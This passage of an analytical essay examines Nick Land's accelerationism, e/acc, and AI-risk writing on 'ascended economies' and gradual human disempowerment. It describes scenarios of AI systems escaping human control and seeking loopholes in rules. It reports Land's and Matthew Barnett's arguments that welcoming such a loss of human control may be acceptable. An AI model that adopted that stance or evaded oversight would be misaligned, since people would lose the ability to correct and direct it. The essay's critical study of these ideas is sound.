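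The best defence of Land is to read him as a forecaster, who doesn't have to justify what he predicts. On this reading, Negarestani removes the grounds for welcoming the process but doesn't refute Land's prediction of it. Land also allows in §14 that research might go against him, so the essay isn't as closed to evidence as Negarestani suggests.

Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, an article in the Lithuanian philosophy journal *Problemos*, also attacks the prediction. He calls Land's attitude to capital "ecstasy", an enthusiasm so strong that it leaves no critical distance. He thinks Land concentrates too much on the half of Deleuze and Guattari's account that describes what capitalism dissolves. He also finds contradictions in the theory, including an apparent one between Land's early philosophy, which describes desire as chaotic and without goals, and his later work, which gives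 history a destination. Land can answer that a process without goals may still have a direction, as natural selection does, and his use of teleonomy in §08 amounts to this answer.

The climate crisis is harder for Land to deal with. Tuomas sets it against Land's vision of a technological singularity, and Williams and Srnicek call it the most critical threat to humanity. A positive feedback loop can destroy the conditions it depends on. If droughts, wars and failed harvests break supply chains before machines can maintain themselves, the explosion ends early. Land's theory allows for this, since he says in §02 that explosions rarely last. But he doesn't estimate whether the collapse or the self-maintaining machines will come first, and his scale in §09 counts rising energy use as improvement regardless of its effect on the atmosphere. A defender could say that a climate that harms people need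 not harm data centres, but this is true only once data centres can run without people.

The moral objection to Land is that he sides with an inhuman process against humanity. Tuomas notes that Deleuze and Guattari describe groups of people freeing themselves from capital, whereas Land describes capital freeing itself from people. Lê and Land both dismiss the question of whether they are "for" this as irrelevant to their philosophy. Yet Land does give advice. He told Monica Sobchak of *The Spectator*, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, that the only agency left to people lies in cooperating with what is happening. Cooperation is unnecessary if the outcome is certain, but if it isn't, cooperation makes a difference and Land owes people a reason to cooperate.

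Land uses the idea of hyperstition, a fiction that makes itself real. If stories about the future help to bring it about, people have good reason to prefer stories in which they survive, and Land is partly responsible for the one he tells. In *Accelerationism, Hyperstition and Myth-Science*, O'Sullivan links hyperstition to "myth-science", a term he takes from the jazz musician Sun Ra and the artist Mike Kelley.

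### What e/acc borrowed

Two pseudonymous Twitter users, Beff Jezos (later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon) and Bayeslord, coined "effective accelerationism" in 2022. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about the dangers of AI. Well-known investors such as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan adopted the label, and Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in 2023.

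In his manifesto, Andreessen credits Land with the term "techno-capital machine", for the combination of technology and markets, and lists him among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. The idea predates "Teleoplexy" by twenty years, since Land wrote of a "technocapital singularity" in the first sentence of "Meltdown" in 1994. The 2014 essay instead used the words "techonomic" and "teleoplexy", which didn't catch on. Andreessen draws on Land's work as a whole, and nothing in his manifesto depends on the later essay.

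The resemblance is closest in the founders' "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" (2022), which begin with thermodynamics. The notes draw on the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter with a steady supply of free energy (energy available to do work, such as the energy in petrol) tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of it. The founders see life, intelligence and markets as products of this tendency, and they want civilization to follow it by capturing more energy. In §09 of "Teleoplexy", Land likewise lists "free energy dissipation" among the things that rise with teleoplexy.

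The shared phrase is weak evidence that e/acc borrowed from Land. He mentions it only as a three-word item in a list and doesn't discuss the physics, while the e/acc founders base their whole case on it. Land and the founders may also have drawn on a common source. Land's list includes "extropy", a word that Californian transhumanists popularised around 1990 for growing order and intelligence, and their ideas were part of the culture in which e/acc arose.

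The appeal to physics also fails as a reason to build AI quickly. A forest fire dissipates free energy much faster than a forest does, but that doesn't make the fire better. Even if matter does tend toward greater dissipation, people still have to decide whether to help it along. Negarestani objects that Land turns what happens into what ought to happen. The objection applies more strongly to e/acc, because its founders openly recommend following the tendency.

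Andreessen takes the opposite view from Land on who benefits from the techno-capital machine. He writes in his manifesto that it may be "the most pro-human thing there is" and that "All the machines work for us." Land says in §07 that the machine becomes its own end. The e/acc founders fall somewhere between the two, since they say in their notes that they have no special loyalty to biological life.

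Andreessen and Land disagree mainly about who the customers will be. Andreessen's promise is plausible as long as firms have to sell to people, but doubtful once machines and firms become each other's main customers, as Land's account requires. Neither says what would keep human demand dominant or what would end that dominance.

Andreessen also reverses Land's view of what drives technological development. He calls for its "conscious and deliberate propulsion", whereas Land argued in §03 that a runaway process needs no advocates. The movement has also found government useful, whereas "Teleoplexy" presents the state mostly as a brake. E/acc supporters in the technology industry backed Donald Trump in 2024, Lê writes, and in office Trump announced the Stargate Project, through which OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX aim to invest up to $500 billion in AI by 2029.

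None of this disqualifies e/acc by the test Land applied to Jehu. Land doesn't mind if his allies expect paradise, as long as they speed things up.

### Land in 2025 and 2026

Land became much better known in the autumn of 2025. *The New Yorker* reports that the podcaster Conrad Flynn, on Tucker Carlson's show, summed up Land's position as a belief that people are using AI to build the demons of the Book of Revelation, and added that "a lot of these guys" hold it. According to Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*, Flynn thought that occult belief among industry insiders mattered more to the AI boom than profit did, and that Land's philosophy had encouraged their ambitions. Andreessen's firm, a16z, soon discussed Land in a podcast episode, Dell, Boyle and colleagues' *Monitoring the Situation #3* (2025).

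Land told Sobchak that by "possession" he means that human thoughts don't all start inside a sealed self. But he insisted that the CCRU's spirit-like "Lemurs" were not metaphors, and accepted "time-traveling AIs from the future" as roughly the right description. His admirers in technology tend to ignore this side of his thought.

In the same interview he said that the present acceleration "isn't progress" and called it "a kind of entropy with speed attached". This seems to conflict with §09, which links teleoplexy to improvement and to extropy, the opposite of entropy. Sobchak had asked him about politics and social media, so he may have meant that human institutions are falling apart while machines improve. Even then, his description differs greatly from Andreessen's upward spiral.

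Early in 2026, about a hundred people gathered at a mansion in San Francisco to welcome Land, who hadn't appeared in public in the United States since 2016. *The New Yorker* reports that David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, hosted the gathering, and that Richard Craib, whose hedge fund Numerai uses AI to trade, had paid for Land's flight. At Numerai, Land particularly admired the chief data officer, who was trying to automate his own job.

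Yarvin joined Land on stage, and the two men, meeting for the first time, struggled to keep a conversation going. When Yarvin suggested that people might sell their organs once machines had taken all the jobs, Land pointed out that robots wouldn't need them. Land said in VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* that he still wanted the world to break up into small company-states but saw nobody who expected it soon. His pessimism puzzled the podcaster Justin Murphy, who thought their side had already won.

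*The New Yorker*'s reporter noticed that the young people who gathered round Land afterwards, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Midjourney, didn't seem especially right-wing. They asked him what would happen next, and what the point of politics or having children was. This is good evidence that some people who build AI find Land interesting, but not that he has changed what they build. VICE's writer says his ideas have begun to influence the policies of the most powerful people on Earth, but names no policy. The accounts in *The New Yorker*, *The Spectator* and VICE never mention "Teleoplexy". They quote or discuss "Meltdown", the Dark Enlightenment and the legend of the CCRU.

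Spike Art Magazine says Land also gets attention because events have partly proved him right. It argues that technology has already subdued people, more by weakening labour protection and dulling minds than through any singularity. Those are real complaints, but critics of capitalism made them long before Land, so they don't set his theory apart.

The musician Grimes asked Land that evening what would happen when AI began to improve itself and shut people out of the loop, and whether anyone could direct it toward human ends or it would simply eat the universe. She said she wanted to make it stop. Land replied that human desire is only a vessel for the feedback between technology and commerce, and predicted that AI would persuade her that a universe eaten by technology "is more beautiful". He may be right that a very persuasive machine could do this, but his prediction gives her no reason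 to want it to happen.

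## How have writers on AI risk used Land's picture?

In May 2016 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs about AI, turned Land's picture of capitalism into a story about a battery company. He first told it in *Book Review: Age of Em* and developed it in a second post, *Ascended Economy?*. He calls an economy "ascended" when it has drifted so far from human control that it no longer has anything to do with people.

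In the book, the economist Robin Hanson forecasts a world in which engineers scan human brains and run them as software. Employers could copy a good worker a thousand times, so wages would fall to the cost of renting the hardware, and the economy might double every month or even every day. Alexander saw a likeness to Land, who also expects economic growth to take over more and more of life. But Hanson writes about the workers in this economy, while Land, as Alexander reads him, expects the economy itself to acquire a kind of agency.

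### The battery company

The story starts with people throughout the company. The inventor hopes to improve the human race, the workers have families to support, and the chief executive wants a bigger yacht. At the end of the chain, a mother buys an electric car to take her child to soccer practice.

Then robots replace the workers, a program that evolves better designs replaces the inventor, and a superintelligent program replaces the chief executive. Each change is good for profits. Next, banks that lend only to increase their own value replace the human shareholders in the first version, and an investment fund run by an algorithm replaces them in the second. Finally, the mother is removed too, and the company sells its batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other companies.

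If the same thing happens everywhere, automated banks lend to automated firms that supply other automated firms. Such an economy could dig mines, build railways and perhaps reach other planets. It would be growing by today's measures, but Alexander calls it "utterly pointless". In the review he adds that no humans are left, because keeping them isn't efficient. He dropped that sentence from the second post, where people may survive as bystanders.

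Alexander was careful about how much of this he attributed to Land. In the review he refers to "my possibly erroneous interpretation", and in the second post he calls the idea "inspired by" Land, because he might have misread him but wanted to credit him. He doesn't name "Teleoplexy" or any other work by Land when discussing him. The story still illustrates §07 of the essay well, because in it production loses every purpose except more production. It leaves out Land's Techonomic Singularity, in which the price system itself becomes intelligent. Alexander's firms may each be very clever, but the story works just as well if the economy as a whole has no mind.

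Alexander also suspects Land of confusing a maximally efficient economy with God. The criticism has some merit, since Land uses the market as the standard for what counts as better. But "Teleoplexy" reads more like a forecast than praise, and Land doesn't claim in it that the outcome will be good for anyone.

The early steps of the story are easy to believe because each one saves the company money, but losing the mother as a customer saves it nothing. A firm would stop serving people only if they could no longer pay, or if other firms offered more for the same batteries. Alexander wrote the second post to answer the many readers who questioned the idea.

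### Can an economy do without customers?

Alexander starts with the simplest loop he can think of, in which one company needs only steel to make mining robots and another needs only mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade indefinitely and fill the universe with steel and robots that nobody wanted. Alexander says he doesn't know enough to tell whether a whole economy could form a closed loop like this, but that a single such loop would be enough.

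He then gives the doubters their best argument. The first companies had to sell to people, the next could sell to companies that sold to people, and so on. Nobody wants a closed loop of companies that sell only to each other, so nobody would pay to set one up, and it could form only by accident. He thinks ownership works similarly, though he questions this himself ("is this right?"). However many companies own other companies, there should be human shareholders at the bottom.

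His example of an accident is a pair of pricing algorithms that pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. It shows that two programs can drive each other far from anything a buyer had in mind. But raising a listed price takes no raw materials, while a loop that lasts has to keep delivering real goods.

Alexander also worries that the economy could drift from its original purpose. A hundred layers of companies might separate a mine from the people it ultimately serves, with each layer wanting something slightly different from what the next one needs. If every layer were 99 per cent faithful and the errors compounded, only about 37 per cent of the original purpose would survive. This calculation ignores the fact that customers at any layer of a real supply chain can refuse to pay for the wrong goods. That correction is weaker where a firm profits without supplying anything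 people want. Alexander mentions plans for floating platforms halfway between New York and London, which would let traders exploit tiny delays between the two markets.

*The Autofac Era*, a later forecast, takes the opposite view of consumers. It predicts that if nobody builds human-level AI within five years, machines will do much of the work while people's purchases continue to drive all economic activity. A reader quoted the battery story and asked why this forecast was more plausible. The author replied that automating consumption removes the reason for producing anything, and that parts of an economy that served only themselves have collapsed as bubbles. The author granted that an economy consisting entirely of such a bubble might sustain itself, but couldn't see how one would form, since the smaller bubbles should burst before they could merge.

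This is a good objection to most routes into an ascended economy, but a weaker one to the steel and robot companies. A bubble bursts when investors stop expecting somebody to pay them. The two companies don't depend on expectations once each gets what it needs from the other, with a little left over for growth. Closing the loop is difficult because in practice it would have to include power stations, chip factories, spare parts and everything needed to make those. Until it closes, the companies need money from outside. Alexander couldn't think why anyone would provide it, but a government that wanted an industrial base able to keep running through a war might pay for most of the loop without meaning to create one.

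### Owners who can't steer

People might also still own everything and lose control. Alexander imagines an economy so large that a few billion people can't think what to do with it, and rich customers order glacier water from Pluto. He thinks this would be a very good outcome for a while if governments gave every citizen some shares.

Companies already cause harm when it is profitable, and regulators struggle to stop them. An automated company would have only the scruples somebody had programmed into it. If its goal was to maximise shareholder value, it might kill its shareholders, because the goal doesn't include keeping them alive. A superintelligent program would look for a loophole in any rule against paving over the Amazon. Regulating companies would therefore become the same problem as building a friendly AI, which Alexander considers much harder.

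He doesn't expect any of this, because he thinks superintelligence would more likely "explode while still in the lab", before anyone could build an economy around it. The ascended economy is his scenario for what follows if human-level AI arrives, growth is fast and no sudden intelligence explosion occurs. Land doesn't need that last condition, because in "Teleoplexy" the explosion happens in the economy.

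### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest academic version of the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over civilization without any AI seizing power, or even seeking it. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, they say, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. AI would remove the need for human work, and then weaken the influence people have through voting and buying.

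A firm that insists on human oversight loses to one that lets AI decide faster. As AI takes over the work, wages stop being the main way money reaches people, so people have less to spend. Expecting automation also adds to it. If students think machines will soon do a job, fewer train for it, which makes employers more dependent on the machines.

Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at about 70 per cent of GDP. This qualifies the remark in Alexander's review that most consumers are already companies, governments and organisations. GDP leaves out goods that firms use up in production, such as the steel in a car, so he could be right about the number of purchases, but households still buy most final goods and services.

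Culture depends on people too. An ideology that ruins its followers usually dies out with them, which limits how harmful it can become. If AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas among themselves, an ideology could outlive the people it harmed. States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, and a government that mistreats its own army may fall. An automated state could do without much of this. The paper compares it to countries that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to taxpayers. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and stayed one, which suggests that established institutions can hold even when the government has another source of money, though Norway's government still relies on Norwegians to run it.

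Kulveit and colleagues argue against relying on one system to fix another. They say that if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, people would depend on the state for their living just as the state was ceasing to depend on them. They suggest measuring how much money AI systems spend without supervision, taxing AI revenue, restricting what AI systems may own and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. But they admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan", since every restriction costs money and countries that refuse it may gain an advantage.

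Kulveit and colleagues cite "Ascended Economy?" twice, once for the idea that AI systems might effectively own themselves and once for self-sufficient groups of automated companies, but they don't cite Land. Any influence from him is therefore second-hand, and other writers reached similar conclusions independently. The paper quotes Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who in 2023 described a closed "production web" of automated companies with no incentive to protect people. Unlike Land, none of these writers needs capital to be a single agent or to have a purpose, even figuratively. Their arguments only require many people and firms to each make the profitable choice.

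### Would it be a bad thing?

When Kulveit (2025) posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett asked whether a peaceful loss of human power might be good. Aristocrats lost much of their influence in the Industrial Revolution, he wrote, but it didn't necessarily make them worse off, and it made most other people better off. People and AI systems might likewise both gain from trade. AI systems might also have interests that matter morally, in which case it would be arbitrary to count only human welfare. He compared them to children, whose parents are usually glad when they grow up and pursue goals of their own.

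Ian Turner asked what people would have to sell once machines did almost everything better. Barnett said they could live on property, as pensioners do, protected by the law. He pointed out that any one person is already helpless against the rest of society but seldom fears it. Turner wasn't persuaded that law could bind a superintelligence. He compared the idea to chimpanzees passing a law to keep people out of their forests. He also asked whether AI systems would earn higher returns on capital than people and eventually own all of it.

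Suppose people own 99.9 per cent of all capital and their holdings grow by 5 per cent a year, while AI systems own the remaining 0.1 per cent and theirs grow by 10 per cent. After about 148 years the AI systems own half, but the human holdings have grown more than a thousandfold. So people could get richer, as Barnett says, and still lose control, as Turner says. Whether they keep their wealth depends on whether the new majority owners continue to respect the law. Barnett's comparison with pensioners doesn't settle that, because the people who uphold pensioners' rights expect to grow old themselves.

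In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson questioned this pessimism on different grounds. He accused Alexander of seeing value only in leisure, sex and wandering thoughts, although Alexander held a demanding job and wrote long essays in his spare time. Hanson also argued that competition wouldn't eliminate these things, because breaks make people more productive and a wandering mind notices hidden problems. His argument is reasonable for copied human minds, at least early on, though he offers no long-term assurances. It doesn't apply to an economy of algorithms that never had human minds.

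### Land's quarrel with AI safety

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. His best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence that turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. If the thesis is true, greater intelligence won't by itself make a machine kind, and designers have to get its goals right beforehand.

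Land rejects it. He starts from Steve Omohundro's argument that an AI with almost any goal would also try to survive, gather resources and improve itself, because these all help it reach the goal. Most safety researchers treat such drives as means. Land wrote, in a passage quoted in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He thinks nature has only ever produced final goals by inflating useful means. Here he applies the reversal of means and ends from "Teleoplexy" to minds.

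Bostrom and those who agree with him can accept everything Omohundro says, because a paperclip maximiser would also improve itself in order to make more paperclips. Land also needs to claim that machines with other goals lose to machines whose only goal is to become more intelligent. That would follow if a paperclip maximiser had to use resources for paperclips that its rivals were investing in self-improvement. But a patient paperclip maximiser could also invest everything in self-improvement, and make paperclips only after it had beaten its rivals.

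jessicata (2024), in *Book review: Xenosystems*, gives Land's case a sympathetic but critical hearing. The reviewer had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and was reading a collection of Land's blog posts. One of these imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land says the only coherent choice is to take it, because to refuse is to trust something above intelligence. He calls the desire to take it the "will-to-think".

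jessicata largely agrees where people are concerned. Our values are vague, and we can't know what we want from a universe we barely understand until we have thought about it, which will change what we want. But Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a safer pill, or first work out which changes to his values he would regard as improvements.

jessicata argues that Land hasn't shown a paperclip maximiser to be impossible, but doesn't accept Bostrom's version of the orthogonality thesis either. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. A trader could keep swapping its drink for one it prefers, charging a penny each time, until it ran out of money. Avoiding every such trap takes a great deal of computation, so only very intelligent agents can have fully consistent preferences. Intelligence therefore affects what kind of goals an agent has, contrary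 to a strict reading of the thesis, but doesn't determine them, since many different sets of preferences are consistent. This seems the best verdict on the dispute. It leaves most of the safety problem unsolved, because a machine could be clever, consistent and indifferent to people.

Land approached AI risk through politics in the 2015 lectures *Anthropol*, named after an imaginary global agency that defends humanity against AI. According to an unsigned summary, also titled *Anthropol*, he asked whether people who discuss the dangers of AI are talking about capitalism without admitting it. He suggested that companies such as Google might already be primitive artificial intelligences, since they can replace any employee and carry on. He also compared life on a universal basic income to life in a zoo, where the animals produce nothing and their keepers look after them. Kulveit and colleagues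 similarly compare powerless people to cattle on an industrial farm, but they mean it as a warning.

Land equated controlling AI with controlling markets in his Incredible Machines remarks of 2014, and he still does in his recent conversation with Lê. When Lê calls politics a "friendly AI project", Land replies that AI safety and anti-capitalism are "at least strongly analogous, if not exactly the same thing". The comparison fits Kulveit and colleagues, whose remedies are taxes, regulation and international agreements, but it fits poorly for a researcher who wants to make a particular model honest, since a company may pay for that work because customers prefer honest products.

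Land and the risk writers can therefore agree on much of the forecast. Both expect competition to push people out of the economy unless societies coordinate to prevent it, and Land allows in §19 that they might. They disagree about whether to want people pushed out. In the review, Alexander grants that his values may be provincial and arbitrary, and asks whether he may defend them anyway. Land would say that such loyalty stops people from thinking further. No fact about markets could settle this disagreement. A fact about machines might matter more to Barnett, because his case for letting go depends on AI systems that can feel. If the ascended economy contained no experience, nobody would be left to benefit from it, however intelligent it was.

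### How far the present economy fits

The long decline in the share of US income going to employees fits the beginning of Alexander's story. Employee pay and benefits fell from between 55 and 60 per cent of gross domestic income around 1970 to the low fifties by the 2010s. Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share as stable at around 60 per cent for over a century, but the numbers aren't directly comparable, because broader measures usually add part of what self-employed people earn.

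Today's AI systems came too late to explain that fall, and profits, rents and interest can grow faster than wages for other reasons. The trend also doesn't show that people are losing their place as customers or owners, which is the strange part of the story. Most of the income that doesn't go to employees still reaches people, including pensioners who own shares in automated companies and spend the dividends on groceries. The AI build-out looks a little more like the story's later stages, with companies buying chips from other companies to fill data centres. But the investors are counting on paying users, and if there are too few, the result will be an ordinary bust.
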